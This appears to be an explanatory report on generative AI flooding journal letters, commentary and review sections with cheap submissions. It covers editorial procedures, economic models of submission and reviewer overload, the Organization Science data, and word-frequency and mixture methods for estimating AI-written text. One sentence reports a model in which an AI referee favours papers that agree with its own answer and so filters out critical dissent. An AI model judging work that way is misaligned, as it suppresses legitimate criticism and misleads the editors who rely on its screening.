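# Generative AI and low-quality submissions to letters, commentary and review sections of journals

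## What are short review and opinion outlets, and how do they choose what to publish?

Scientific journals mostly publish research articles, which report something the authors measured, tested or proved. They also publish letters from readers about recent articles, commentaries by specialists, and review articles that summarise what other people have found. Computer science also has position papers, which are similar to commentaries and argue for a view about the field. Authors can produce all of these without a laboratory, patients or a new dataset, but they used to have to do the reading, thinking and writing themselves.

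Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do most of the writing for an author and let the author skip the rest of the work too. Anyone can paste an article into one and have a fluent letter about it within minutes. Pandey (2026), in *The crisis of manufactured scholarship*, reports that editors at major journals receive near-identical critiques within days of a study's publication. How badly this can hurt a journal depends largely on arrangements that predate LLMs, above all who may submit and who has to read the submissions.

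### The formats

A letter to the editor is a short comment on an article that the same journal recently published. A good example is *Potential Unintended Effects of Medicare's Bundled Payments for Care Improvement Program* (2019), a letter to JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. Researchers had studied whether a Medicare scheme that bundles the payments for an episode of care led hospitals to perform more hip and knee replacements. They estimated that volume grew 0.32% more in markets where hospitals took part, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06% to 0.69%, and concluded that the scheme had no association with volume. The letter objected that this conclusion had statistical and practical problems. Because the interval includes increases of up to 0.69%, the study failed to detect an effect but did not show that there was none.

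Making that point took a close reading of the paper and some statistics, but no new data. Other letters report new observations. In 1961 the obstetrician William McBride wrote a few sentences to The Lancet about birth defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, and asked whether other doctors had seen the same. Pandey counts thalidomide among the cases in which correspondence advanced medicine.

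Letters are short because journals insist on it. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, collected the rules of 330 leading journals, 15 in each of 22 disciplines, as they stood around the end of 2019. Where a journal set a word limit for letters, the median was 500 words. Medicine was stricter. The New England Journal of Medicine allowed 175 words and three weeks from the article's publication, The Lancet 250 words and two weeks, JAMA 400 words and four weeks. The Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine's *Letter to the Editor* page asks for fewer than 300 words, with at most five references, within six weeks. (Some journals also use the word "letter" for something else entirely. The "scientific letters" of SAMA Journals' *Scientific letters/short reports* are small research papers of up to 1,500 words,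 with methods and results.)

A commentary, also called a viewpoint or perspective, is a longer opinion article. It may criticise one paper, put a new finding in context, or argue about policy, and it also doesn't need new data. Hardwicke and colleagues, who counted only commentaries that could be used to criticise published work, found a median limit of 1,200 words. The biology journal ICB allows 2,000.

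Review articles are either narrative or systematic. In a narrative review, the author decides which studies to discuss and what story to tell about them; a short one runs to a few thousand words. In a systematic review, researchers first fix a question and a search method, then collect every study that meets their criteria, and often pool the results in a meta-analysis. They run no new experiments, but they have to screen and extract data from what may be thousands of papers, and a reader can repeat the search to check their work. Readers can't check a narrative review this way, and an author who has read 20 papers can produce text that looks much the same as text by one who has read 200.

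Position papers can be as long as research papers, eight or nine pages at the large machine-learning conferences. They may include evidence, but their contribution is the argument.

### From a reader's desk to PubMed

A doctor who spots a flaw in a trial might write a 300-word letter about it and submit it through the journal's online system. An editor reads it first and has wide discretion to reject it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, lets editors turn down letters that are irrelevant, uninteresting or lacking in cogency, but its *Correspondence* rules also require them to allow a range of opinions. Refusing a manuscript without sending it to outside reviewers is called a desk rejection. It takes less work than any other decision a journal can make, but someone still has to read the manuscript.

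In *Handling of post publication critiques* (2021), a flowchart from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), editors are asked whether the journal wants to consider the letter at all, whether the letter sticks to the substance of the article or attacks the authors, and whether it offers evidence or data. If it doesn't offer any, COPE tells the editor to ask the writer for some, and to reject the letter if the claim turns out to have no support. Letters with trivial or mistaken objections are also rejected. If an objection is serious, the editor may decide to correct or retract the original article instead of publishing the letter.

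If the objection looks valid, the editor sends the letter to the authors it criticises and gives them a deadline for a reply. If they do not reply, COPE advises journals to publish the letter anyway, with a note about the missing response. JMIR Publications, a publisher of digital-health journals, gives authors four weeks and 500 words to respond, after which its staff may proceed without a reply. COPE also recommends publishing both sides together and limiting each to one article, so that the exchange ends.

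Research articles normally go through peer review, in which an editor sends a manuscript to outside experts, who advise on whether to publish it and what to fix. Letters usually do not. Hardwicke and colleagues found that only 24 of the 118 journals with a letters section mentioned outside review of letters in their guidelines, even as an option. For commentaries, 47 of the 85 journals with such a section did. According to Maier (2026), in *Letter Mills*, an essay that attacks AI-written criticism of research, The Lancet's instructions of February 2025 state that letters are not usually peer reviewed. By contrast, Pandey writes that the World Journal of Surgical Oncology puts every letter through the same review as a research article, and publishes very few.

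At many journals, a letter may be published without an impartial expert reading it. The only people who see it beforehand are an editor, who may know little about the subject, and the authors it criticizes, who know the subject well but have good reason to dislike the letter.

Nature has different rules for Matters Arising, its format for critical comments on papers it has published. According to Maier, critics must first send their concerns to the original authors. If the authors don't reply (Nature gives two weeks as an example), critics can say so and submit. Editors then screen the comment, ask the original authors for a formal response, and use peer review. BMC Agriculture's rules for its own *Matters Arising* are similar, with peer review and usually a published reply. Peer review improves the journal's screening. But because Nature's critics must contact the original authors before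 an editor screens the comment, the authors may spend days answering a complaint that an editor would have rejected in ten minutes.

The last step is indexing, in which a database records the article so that searches can find it. In medicine the main database is MEDLINE, which most people search through PubMed, the free search site of the US National Library of Medicine. A published letter gets its own entry there, with a title, authors and a journal name, much as a report of a clinical trial does. ICMJE notes that MEDLINE leaves out comments on a journal's website unless the journal later publishes them on a numbered page.

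According to BMJ's *Rapid responses* page, anyone may post a response of up to 600 words under an article. An editor checks it, but it isn't peer reviewed, given a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) or indexed in outside databases. Letters in BMJ journals get all three, and editors sometimes promote a rapid response to a letter. The same text can therefore end up as a website comment or as a publication on a CV. Universities and employers often count publications, so there is more reason to mass-produce letters than rapid responses. Pandey, an editor, also complains that PubMed often labels letters ambiguously, so automated tools can mistake them for original research, but gives no count of how often this happens.

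### Who may submit

Letters sections are open to anyone so that criticism can come from people the editor would not have thought to ask. Many journals also accept reviews and commentaries from anyone. Preprint servers are even more open. On these websites, such as arXiv, authors post papers before peer review or without it. Moderators look at submissions but do not referee them, so BMJ warns against using preprints to guide clinical practice.

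Editors of the best-known review journals mostly approach authors themselves. At Annual Reviews, a nonprofit publisher, a committee of specialists picks the topics for each journal. Annual Reviews' *The Purpose and Value of Reviews* explains that the committees then invite authors based on their reputation, achievements and publication record, and assess the manuscripts for accuracy, rigor and balance. Elsevier's *Current Opinion journals* publish reviews in the life sciences and neighbouring fields. The *Guide for authors* for one of them, Current Opinion in Colloid and Interface Science, says the journal publishes invited papers only and asks people not to send anything it has not commissioned.

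The Trends journals, from Elsevier's imprint Cell Press, commission articles, but some also consider proposals. *Trends in Cell Biology* commissions all its articles from leading scientists and then has them reviewed, while Cell Press invites would-be authors to write to the editor of *Trends in Cancer* with ideas for reviews and opinion pieces. According to Manusights' *Trends in Biochemical Sciences Submission Guide*, a commercial firm's advice to authors, that journal's editor commissions most articles and considers short proposals, but strongly discourages people from sending a whole manuscript. The journal takes no systematic reviews, which leaves it with the kind of review that an LLM imitates most easily, so it relies on invitations for protection.

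A proposal is about a page long, and an editor can judge it before anyone has to judge a full article. *How to prepare a proposal for a review article*, an Elsevier webinar with the editor of Trends in Biotechnology, lists the usual contents as a description of the planned article, the reason it suits the journal, a list of key papers, and perhaps something about the authors' expertise. The Academy of Management requires a proposal from everyone who wants to write for its review journal, the Annals. According to the Academy's *What kinds of proposals are a good fit for ANNALS*, the topic should have roughly 150 to 500 published articles on it, the authors should name earlier reviews of it, and the proposal should be based on work they have already done.

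An LLM can write a proposal as easily as a letter, but an editor can reject a bad proposal in a few minutes. A bad review article might take an editor an afternoon and two outside experts a day each. Commissioning reduces the load further because it excludes unsolicited manuscripts. Under either arrangement, an invited professor could still have a chatbot write the article. That is a risk to quality, but these articles arrive one at a time, from people the editor chose and can decline to ask again.

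Some outlets are therefore much more vulnerable than others to a flood of submissions. Medical letters sections are probably the most exposed, because anyone may submit, letters are very short, outside review is rare, and published letters are listed in PubMed. Preprint servers and journals that accept unsolicited narrative reviews are almost as exposed. Annual Reviews is at little risk from volume. Several journals have changed their procedures because of AI, but most of the differences between outlets predate it.

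### What a failed letters section would cost readers

The main loss would be published criticism of published research. Peer reviewers miss flaws, and a letter is often the only place where a trial's readers can learn that someone competent has found one. In *Unjustified Restrictions on Letters to the Editor* (2005), the statistician Douglas Altman argued that every journal should have a correspondence page and that short deadlines for letters amount to a "statute of limitations" on pointing out errors.

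Few research articles receive a published critique, even in journals that accept them. Hardwicke and colleagues checked 2,066 research articles published in such journals in 2018 and found that 39 of them (1.9%) had a critique linked from the article's page. The share was 13% in clinical medicine, but 15 of the 22 disciplines had no critiques in the sample. Only two of the 58 critiques led to a correction. Authors replied to 44 and maintained their conclusions in 41 of those replies.

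Despite these numbers, letters sections still seem useful. A letter can help readers even when the authors concede nothing, because a doctor who opens the trial also finds the objection and the answer, and can decide which is better. The substitutes have not done well either. PubMed Commons, a service for commenting on articles inside PubMed, closed in 2018 because few people used it. PubPeer, an independent commenting site, survives, but readers have to know to look there.

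The same sample also shows why editors cannot easily identify good letters by their form. A typical critique was about 250 words long. Fifty-one of the 58 contained no new data or analysis, and most of them questioned how the authors had interpreted their results. An LLM can produce text of that length and kind on request, well within a two-week deadline. A statistician who wants to obtain the data and rerun the analysis will usually miss that deadline.

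## Why does cheap text bring more submissions than editors can check?

Until recently, writing a letter for publication took several hours, which deterred most people who had little to say. That effort helped editors by filtering submissions, though nobody had planned it that way. LLMs have largely removed this filter, but someone at the journal still has to read whatever arrives.

### When a letter is worth sending

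For an author who only wants the publication, submitting makes sense if the chance of acceptance, multiplied by the value of a publication, exceeds the effort of writing plus any fee. Bergstrom and Gross (2026) build a mathematical model of journals on almost the same rule in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*. In their model, the author who is only just willing to submit has a chance of acceptance equal to the cost of submitting divided by the value of getting in. When the cost falls or the value rises, authors with worse chances start submitting too.

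As an invented example, suppose a published letter is worth 40 hours of work to its author, and the journal charges no fee. Writing the letter by hand takes eight hours, mostly spent reading the trial and checking whether the objection holds up, so it is worth sending only if the chance of acceptance is above 8/40, or 20%. With an LLM, the letter takes 15 minutes, and the break-even chance drops to 0.25/40, or about 0.6%, which is one acceptance in 160 letters.

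An LLM also gives authors who only want a longer CV a reason to send many bad letters instead of one careful one. An author with eight free hours could write one careful letter with, say, a 30% chance of acceptance, or 0.3 expected publications. With an LLM, the author could produce 32 quick letters in the same time. Even if each had only a 3% chance, together they would yield 0.96 expected publications, about three times as many.

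Real authors also overestimate their chances. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites a survey at a large computer-science conference in which the median author put the chance of acceptance at 70%, although the conference accepted about 25% of papers. If letter writers overestimate their chances by the same factor, an author who believes their chance is at the 20% cut-off really has a chance of about 7%.

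Extra letters take up the time of editors and the authors they criticise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the journal used to receive 20 letters a month and now receives 200, and that an editor needs 20 minutes to read a letter, look at the article it criticises and decide. The editor's monthly work on letters goes from about 7 hours to 67. Suppose also that the editor finds one in ten of the 180 extra letters plausible enough to send to the criticised authors, who spend six hours on each reply. That adds another 108 hours. In total, the extra letters take up 168 hours of editors' and authors' time, compared with the 45 hours their senders spent on them.

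When a letter took eight hours to write, the same 180 letters would have taken 1,440 hours, more than eight times as long as recipients spend dealing with them. At 15 minutes a letter, recipients spend nearly four times as long as the writers.

The totals depend heavily on how quickly an editor can be sure that a letter is bad. If five minutes per letter is enough, and the editor forwards none of the extra letters, they take 15 hours a month, which is annoying but manageable. Bad letters that look good take the most time.

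### What a published letter earns

The 40 hours above is a guess, because good estimates of what a letter is worth to a career are hard to find, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If a letter is worth only five hours of work to its author, someone writing only for their CV wouldn't spend eight hours writing it by hand, even if acceptance were certain. With an LLM, the same letter is worth sending if its chance of acceptance is above 5%, so a low reward no longer keeps these authors out.

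The reward for publishing a letter is mostly a line on a CV, since a hiring committee or a bonus scheme that counts PubMed entries may not distinguish letters from research papers. In *AI-Augmented Research*, an economic model of writing that takes little effort, Kuhle (2026) assumes that every paper brings its author some private benefit even if nobody reads it, and gives publication counts in hiring as the example. That assumption seems to fit letters even better than research papers, since few people expect a letter to attract many readers. A letter can also raise the citation counts of its author and the author's university, since even five references leave room for several to the author's own work. Whether those citations help in a particular ranking or promotion depends on its rules.

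Journals also have a reason to like letters, because letters can raise a journal's impact factor. To calculate it, the company Clarivate counts the citations made in a given year to anything the journal published in the previous two years, then divides by the number of research articles and reviews the journal published in those two years. Citations to letters and citations made in letters both count in the top of that fraction, but the letters themselves do not count in the bottom. A journal with 200 articles and 600 citations has an impact factor of 3.0. If it also prints 100 letters that bring in 50 more citations, the factor rises to 3.25.

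By contrast, publishing more research articles tends to lower a journal's impact factor, as Künzli, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Desk Rejection Decisions*, based on their experience of editing the International Journal of Public Health. The boost from letters is limited, though, because a letter mostly cites an article from a few weeks or months earlier, and citations made in the same calendar year as the article don't count.

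Review articles bring more career credit than letters because they count as full articles and tend to attract more citations than even research papers do. Authors who need a reference for a general statement often cite a review. Reviews also used to take far longer to write than letters, so an LLM saves weeks of work on a narrative review, compared with hours on a letter.

LLMs have the most effect on people who wouldn't otherwise have written at all. A doctor who has found a real error and wants it corrected would probably have written the letter anyway, though an LLM might save them an evening.

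### Why editors can no longer rely on good prose

An editor with 20 minutes can't rerun a trial's statistics, so they look for signs that the writer knows the subject. Good prose used to be one of these signs, because someone who hadn't read the trial would have struggled to write a clear paragraph that described it correctly, named its weak point and cited the right literature. Economists call this a costly signal. Editors can use it to tell good work from bad only as long as people with bad work find it hard to copy.

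Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, argues that writing a plausible manuscript is now largely a matter of following rules, while judging one is not. Fourie cites Galdin and Silbert's study of a large freelancing platform. Employers there used to pay extra for well-written applications, but stopped once LLMs arrived because good writing no longer separated strong applicants from weak ones.

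Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) compared how sophisticated the writing in research manuscripts was with their later success in getting published. More sophisticated writing went with more success among papers written without LLMs but, according to Achim (2026) in *The Verification Bottleneck*, with less success among LLM-assisted papers. An editor who still treats elaborate prose as a good sign would therefore do worse on LLM-assisted manuscripts than one who ignores it.

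Judging submissions by their prose was also unfair to good scientists who wrote clumsy English, so losing that signal isn't all bad. Fourie notes that output has grown fastest among people who write outside their first language. Some of the new submissions presumably come from people who had something to say but used to find it too hard to write.

The loss seems especially serious for letters. An editor can look at a research paper's tables, methods and sometimes data, but a 250-word letter contains only prose, so the editor has to go back to the original article to check whether the letter is right.

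### How overload can feed on itself

The cost-benefit rule explains why submissions rise. Economists and biologists have also modelled what happens once reviewers and editors can't keep up.

In Bergstrom and Gross's model, an elite journal can publish a fixed share of its field's papers and uses reviewers to help choose them. Authors know roughly how good their work is, so when reviewing is accurate, those with weak papers submit them elsewhere and the journal doesn't have to review them. When submissions rise, editors must ask more of their best reviewers or turn to worse ones, which makes decisions less accurate. Weak papers then have a better chance of acceptance, so more authors submit them and submissions rise again. Because of this loop, a temporary surge in submissions outlasts its cause.

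Bergstrom and Gross don't consider AI in that argument. Their model assumes the papers already exist and leaves out the effort of writing them, so it can account for easily generated text only by making papers easier to submit. That probably understates the problem, since people also use LLMs to produce papers that nobody would otherwise have written.

Desk rejection should help. In the model, authors, readers and reviewers all gain when a single journal uses it sensibly, though they gain less as the editor's first look becomes less accurate. To test how accurate that look might be, Künzli and colleagues had three co-editors-in-chief judge the same 30 submissions independently. The editors rejected 14, 24 and 18 of them, and all three agreed on only 13. After second opinions they agreed on 20. The sample was small and came from one public health journal, and the editors disagreed mainly about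 novelty, which matters less for a letter. Still, an author who gets a different editor may well get a different decision, so it can be worth trying again with a weak paper.

In Kuhle's model of attention, each author has a reputation, which is the probability that a paper of theirs is correct. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it, or spend effort checking it. Checking is better than ignoring if the author's reputation times the value of a correct result exceeds the effort of checking. It is better than trusting if the probability of an error times the damage from one exceeds that effort. Readers therefore check only papers by authors with middling reputations.

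Kuhle values a correct result at 1 and the damage from a wrong one at 2. If the attention a check takes is worth 0.3 on the same scale, readers ignore authors whose papers are right less than 30% of the time, trust those who are right at least 85% of the time, and check everyone in between. As writing gets easier, more papers compete for the same attention, so the attention each check takes becomes worth more. At 0.6, readers check only authors who are right 60% to 70% of the time. At two-thirds, they check nobody, and believe or ignore each paper according to who wrote it. The number of papers keeps growing while the number checked stays the same, so the share checked falls towards zero.

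Kuhle also applies the model to journals, where desk rejection corresponds to ignoring a text, refereeing to checking it, and acceptance on the author's name to trusting it. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues which suggests that names already matter to referees. When a manuscript listed only its Nobel laureate co-author, 23% of referees recommended rejection, compared with 65% when it listed only the junior co-author. Relying on names would be a bad way for an editor to handle 200 letters, because it would shut out the unknown critics whom open submission is meant to let in.

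Achim's model gives a larger role to what the editor can see. Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only its scope, roughly how ambitious it is. Ambitious work takes weak researchers more effort, so scope helps the editor tell weak from strong and decide how closely reviewers should look at each paper. When papers take less effort to produce, ambition becomes easier to fake. The editor can respond by demanding more scope, but reviewers have to check that too, and eventually this would take more time than they have. The editor then has to treat weak and strong researchers more alike. More scrutiny goes to weak work, so reviewers find reviewing less worthwhile and offer less of their time.

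In this model, making work easier to produce eventually stops adding to the stock of verified knowledge and can reduce it, even if the editor does everything right. Easier writing does harm only because it hides which work is good, so the stock would never fall if the editor could see quality directly. Total welfare could still rise, because researchers save so much effort.

Achim's mechanism, as it stands, fits letters least well, because a journal with a 250-word limit can't ask for more ambitious letters. But that limit arguably means letters editors start near the bad end of the model, since they can demand little that would separate a careful critic from a careless one. Kuhle's account of attention and names looks closer to their situation, as does the simple rule for when to submit.

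In all three models, more submissions can leave readers with less reliable work. Editors can use LLMs too, which might offset this effect. In Kuhle's model, readers check more authors, including unknown ones, if AI reduces the attention needed for a check by a larger proportion than it reduces the effort of writing. An editor could already use an LLM to confirm that a letter's references exist and that its figures match the article. But Fourie points out that authors can run the same tools before submitting and fix whatever the tools would catch, which makes a paper more likely to pass screening without improving what it contributes.

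Another problem with letting an AI judge the argument itself is that it may reject letters for disagreeing with it. Kuhle shows that an AI referee that favours papers agreeing with its own answer will filter out dissent, including the dissent that would have corrected it, and critical letters are dissent almost by definition. An AI that could reliably tell when a critic is right would solve this problem, and it would probably also write better letters than most critics do.

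### What happened at one management journal

The best test of the submission rule comes from Organization Science, a leading management journal whose editors set up an AI task force with access to all submissions. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report on 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. They used an AI-text detector to estimate how much of each abstract was AI-written, from 0 to 100%, and compared the scores with the editors' decisions.

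Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. By comparison, they rose by 20% during the Covid pandemic. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the earlier period includes its first year and the comparison isn't a clean before-and-after. Over the full period, papers with little or no AI writing became less common, while every category of AI-assisted paper grew.

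The editors' decisions on papers submitted after ChatGPT's release differ sharply by AI score:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without outside review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with a little AI writing did as well as those with none. Editors desk-rejected 62% of papers with more than 30% AI writing, compared with 43% of papers below that level. Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that editors were spotting AI and punishing it, given the years involved. They found that AI-heavy abstracts were harder to read, with longer words and more jargon, although these abstracts had less hedging and more specifics such as numbers. Readability explained only a small part of the gap in rejections.

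This is what the submission rule predicts. When writing gets cheap, the extra papers come from authors who would previously have judged their chances too poor, and editors reject more of them. One further result supports that reading. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author with more and less AI writing, the AI score no longer had a significant effect on decisions. The difference seems to lie more in which authors lean on AI than in what AI does to a given author's paper. (It could also be that too few authors submitted both kinds of paper for an effect to show.)

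The task force also checked whether the rise was bigger where incentives to publish are stronger. The University of Texas at Dallas ranks business schools by how much they publish in 24 journals, including Organization Science. After the ranking began in 2005, some schools published much more in those journals, and others hardly reacted. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 schools from the first group with 48 from the second that had similar records before 2005. After ChatGPT, schools in the first group increased their submissions by about 0.1 a month more than their matches, or a little over one paper a year each. Nearly all of the difference came from papers with AI scores above 15%. The effect is smaller and statistically weaker without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, and the authors call their measure of incentives noisy.

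The study has no comparison journal, so it can't prove that AI caused the whole 42% rise. Some authors would have submitted anyway and switched to writing with AI. But the growth came in AI-assisted papers, editors thought the AI-heavy ones were worse, and the rise was larger at schools that had responded to publication counts before. It is hard to think of another explanation that fits all three findings.

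Organization Science coped by recruiting more volunteer editors. It went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, and some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. The journal's published papers are still overwhelmingly human-written, so the screening has worked so far. Organization Science is prestigious enough to find about 35 more volunteers, but a small medical journal with one letters editor probably isn't.

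### More papers per author, and fewer willing reviewers

Scientists who adopt LLMs also post more preprints. Kusumegi and colleagues compared adopters with non-adopters across arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, in a study period ending in June 2024. Gartenberg and colleagues cite the result as 36% more preprints for adopters, while Achim gives a range of 24% to 89% depending on the field and the researcher. Some of that gap may not be due to LLMs, because scientists who take up new tools may be the ones whose output was about to grow anyway.

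Later figures are more striking. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) counts authors of mathematics preprints on arXiv from January to August 2026. The number with at least five submissions was 81.6% higher than in the same months of 2025, and the number with at least ten was 170.1% higher, while mathematics listings as a whole rose by 33.5%. These prolific authors are still rare (0.49% of active authors reached ten papers), and their papers aren't necessarily bad. AI became much better at mathematics in 2026, and some of the growth is surely real results, but it still means more papers to check.

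Meanwhile, reviewers have become harder to recruit. Silverchair, which runs the submission system ScholarOne, analysed eight years of the system's records for a 2026 report. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to a summary by NISO, the US standards body for libraries and publishers (*New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review*, 2026). Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review.

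The number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, so these numbers don't necessarily show a collapse in goodwill. Twice as many invitations at half the acceptance rate gives about the same number of agreed reviews, so reviewers as a group seem to be doing roughly as much as before. But the pool of reviewers grew by 54%, so the average reviewer agrees to fewer reviews.

Many journals were already short of reviewers when LLMs arrived. Achim cites figures for six journals in ecology and evolution, where the share of invitations that led to a review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Künzli and colleagues say that about 35% of scientists invited by the International Journal of Public Health accepted until the pandemic, but that fewer than 5% do now, and that editors have to approach 20 to 40 people to get two reviews. This shortage makes Bergstrom and Gross's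 loop more worrying than it would have been 20 years ago.

Some journals report much faster growth than Organization Science. In November 2026, the editors of Learning, Media and Technology, an education journal, published an editorial on LLM-assisted submissions. *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles* (Belshaw, 2026) relays the editorial's figures: about 300 manuscripts a year five years ago, about 1,300 last year, and more than 2,000 expected in 2026. These counts don't show how much of the growth is due to AI, since journals can also grow for other reasons.

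The editorial also describes the publisher as "very content with the increase in copy". Belshaw complains that the editorial's remedies still fall mostly on individual authors, even though universities reward long publication lists and publishers earn money from volume. That's a fair point, because the submission rule depends on the value of a publication as well as the effort of writing it. If publications counted for less, authors would submit fewer pieces even when writing is easy.

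### How far this carries over to letters and reviews

Organization Science publishes research articles, Kusumegi and Nee and their colleagues counted preprints, and the Silverchair and Learning, Media and Technology figures don't separate letters from other manuscripts. Evidence of a surge in letters therefore has to come from elsewhere. There are reasons to expect LLMs to affect letters more than research articles. A researcher who uses an LLM to write up a survey still has to run the survey, and the writing may be a small part of the work. Reading and writing are nearly all the work of a letter, and an author who doesn't care about quality can use an LLM to skip almost all of it.

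The shortage of reviewers matters less for letters, because most journals don't send them out for review. The work falls on the editor and the criticised authors, and Silverchair's statistics cover neither. Rejected letters also tend not to be resubmitted elsewhere, because a letter about a trial published in The Lancet is not much use to another journal. A rejected research paper usually goes on to another journal, where it needs more reviewers.

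Narrative reviews are much closer to research papers because they need outside experts to assess them. At 4.5 invitations per report, an editor who wants two reports has to invite about nine people. If the reports are unfavourable, the author can send the same article to another journal the next day, and the editor there has to invite about nine more.

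## How can anyone tell that a letter or review was written by AI?

Editors assessing a letter or review, and researchers measuring how much of the growth in submissions comes from AI, have to rely on the text because they can't see how it was written. LLMs use some words and sentence patterns far more often than people do. Researchers can use word counts and mixture models to estimate from these patterns how common AI writing is in a large collection. Classifiers such as Pangram use the patterns to classify individual texts.

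### Counting words that became too common

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used 15.1 million PubMed abstracts to measure how much more often words appeared in 2024 than earlier years would have predicted. For each word, they found the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. They extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to get an expected share for 2024, then subtracted that from the actual share. Epidemiologists measured excess deaths during Covid in the same way, by comparing actual deaths with the number predicted from earlier years.

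"Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, and "delves" was 28 times as common as expected. The words that suddenly became common during the pandemic were about the subject matter, such as "remdesivir". Nearly all of those that did so in 2024 were stylistic, which suggests that people had changed how they wrote.

If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, then presumably at least 5.2% of abstracts went through an LLM. Many LLM-edited abstracts don't contain that word, so Kobak and colleagues also counted abstracts with at least one word from a longer list. The excess was 13.6 points for a list of 291 rarer words and 13.4 points for a separate list of ten common words. They averaged the two and concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

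The true share was probably much higher. When an LLM rewrites an abstract that would have contained "potential" anyway, the count doesn't change. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for this by dividing the excess by the share of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word. They expected "these" in 33% of abstracts from December 2025 and found it in 50%. Only the other 67% could have added to the count, so at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of abstracts had gone through an LLM.

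They then looked for the word list that gave the highest reliable estimate, assuming that nearly every LLM-edited text contains at least one word from a long enough list. This method raises the estimate for 2024 abstracts to 31%. For full papers, the estimate is 52% in 2024 and 89% in December 2025. These figures include papers where an LLM only polished a few paragraphs.

These methods measure how far wording has moved from its earlier trend. Reading the result as a minimum for AI use takes further assumptions, as *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out. People may pick up LLM words from what they read, or avoid them for fear of looking like a chatbot. LLMs' habits also change, so a drop in one word's frequency doesn't necessarily mean that AI use has declined. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports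 that the share of abstracts containing "crucial" in journals published by MDPI rose from 3.5% in 2022 to 9.9% in 2024, then fell to 7.9% in 2025.

Neither headline figure covers letters. Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts, which letters usually don't have. Holzwarth and colleagues included only papers with introduction, methods, results and discussion sections, which also excludes most narrative reviews.

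### Treating a collection as a mixture

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimate alpha, the share of text in a collection that an LLM wrote or substantially changed. They developed the method on peer reviews at AI conferences. They took reviews from before ChatGPT, had an LLM write its own reviews from the same instructions, and measured how often each adjective appeared in the human and AI sentences. Then they looked for the mixture of the two that best matched the adjectives in newer reviews.

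This simplified example uses one word and invented numbers. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 2% of human sentences, 20% of AI sentences and 5% of sentences in a new set. If alpha is the share of the new set written by AI, then 2% × (1 − alpha) + 20% × alpha = 5%, so alpha is 3/18, or about 17%.

The real method uses all the adjectives together. For each sentence x, it calculates P(x), the probability of the sentence's combination of adjectives in human writing, and Q(x), the probability in AI writing. It then estimates the share of AI-written sentences, alpha, without classifying each sentence. The estimate is the alpha that maximises the sum of log[(1 − alpha)P(x) + alpha Q(x)] over all sentences.

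To test this, Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, and their estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. On real reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, alpha rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% after. Proofreading with ChatGPT barely changed alpha, but using an LLM to expand a reviewer's outline into full paragraphs raised it. A high alpha can therefore include reviews in which a person came up with every point. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later applied the same kind of estimate to 1.1 million papers and preprints in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*.

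The method depends on having human reference texts that resemble the collection. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) built one benchmark from papers in all countries and fields and applied it to papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when the correct estimate was about zero. The average estimate was only 4.4%, but it was 17% in economics and management and below 1% in mathematics. It was about 9% for the United States and at most 1% for Russia. Evidently, some people already wrote a bit like ChatGPT. Using separate benchmarks for each country and field cut the spread of these estimates by about two-thirds.

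### Correcting for false positives

Reviews have the same problem. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applied the alpha method to computer-science abstracts posted on arXiv between 2020 and 2022. The estimated AI share was 1.9% for ordinary papers and 13.1% for reviews, which included position papers. Almost all of that must be error, because ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022.

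They corrected for it with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The test's sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches. Its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The apparent share of cases is made up of the real cases the test catches and the healthy people it wrongly flags:

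apparent share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (apparent share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the apparent AI share of a set of reviews is 30%, the false-positive rate is 13.1% and the method misses no AI text, the true share is (0.30 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131), or about 19%. Using the 1.9% false-positive rate from ordinary papers would give 29%, so reviews need their own correction.

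Elazar and Antoniak assume that their method misses no AI-written reviews. If it missed a fifth of them, the true share would be 25%. They also have to assume that the false-positive rate has stayed the same since 2022, which nobody can check directly because nobody knows which recent papers are free of AI.

### Judging a single text

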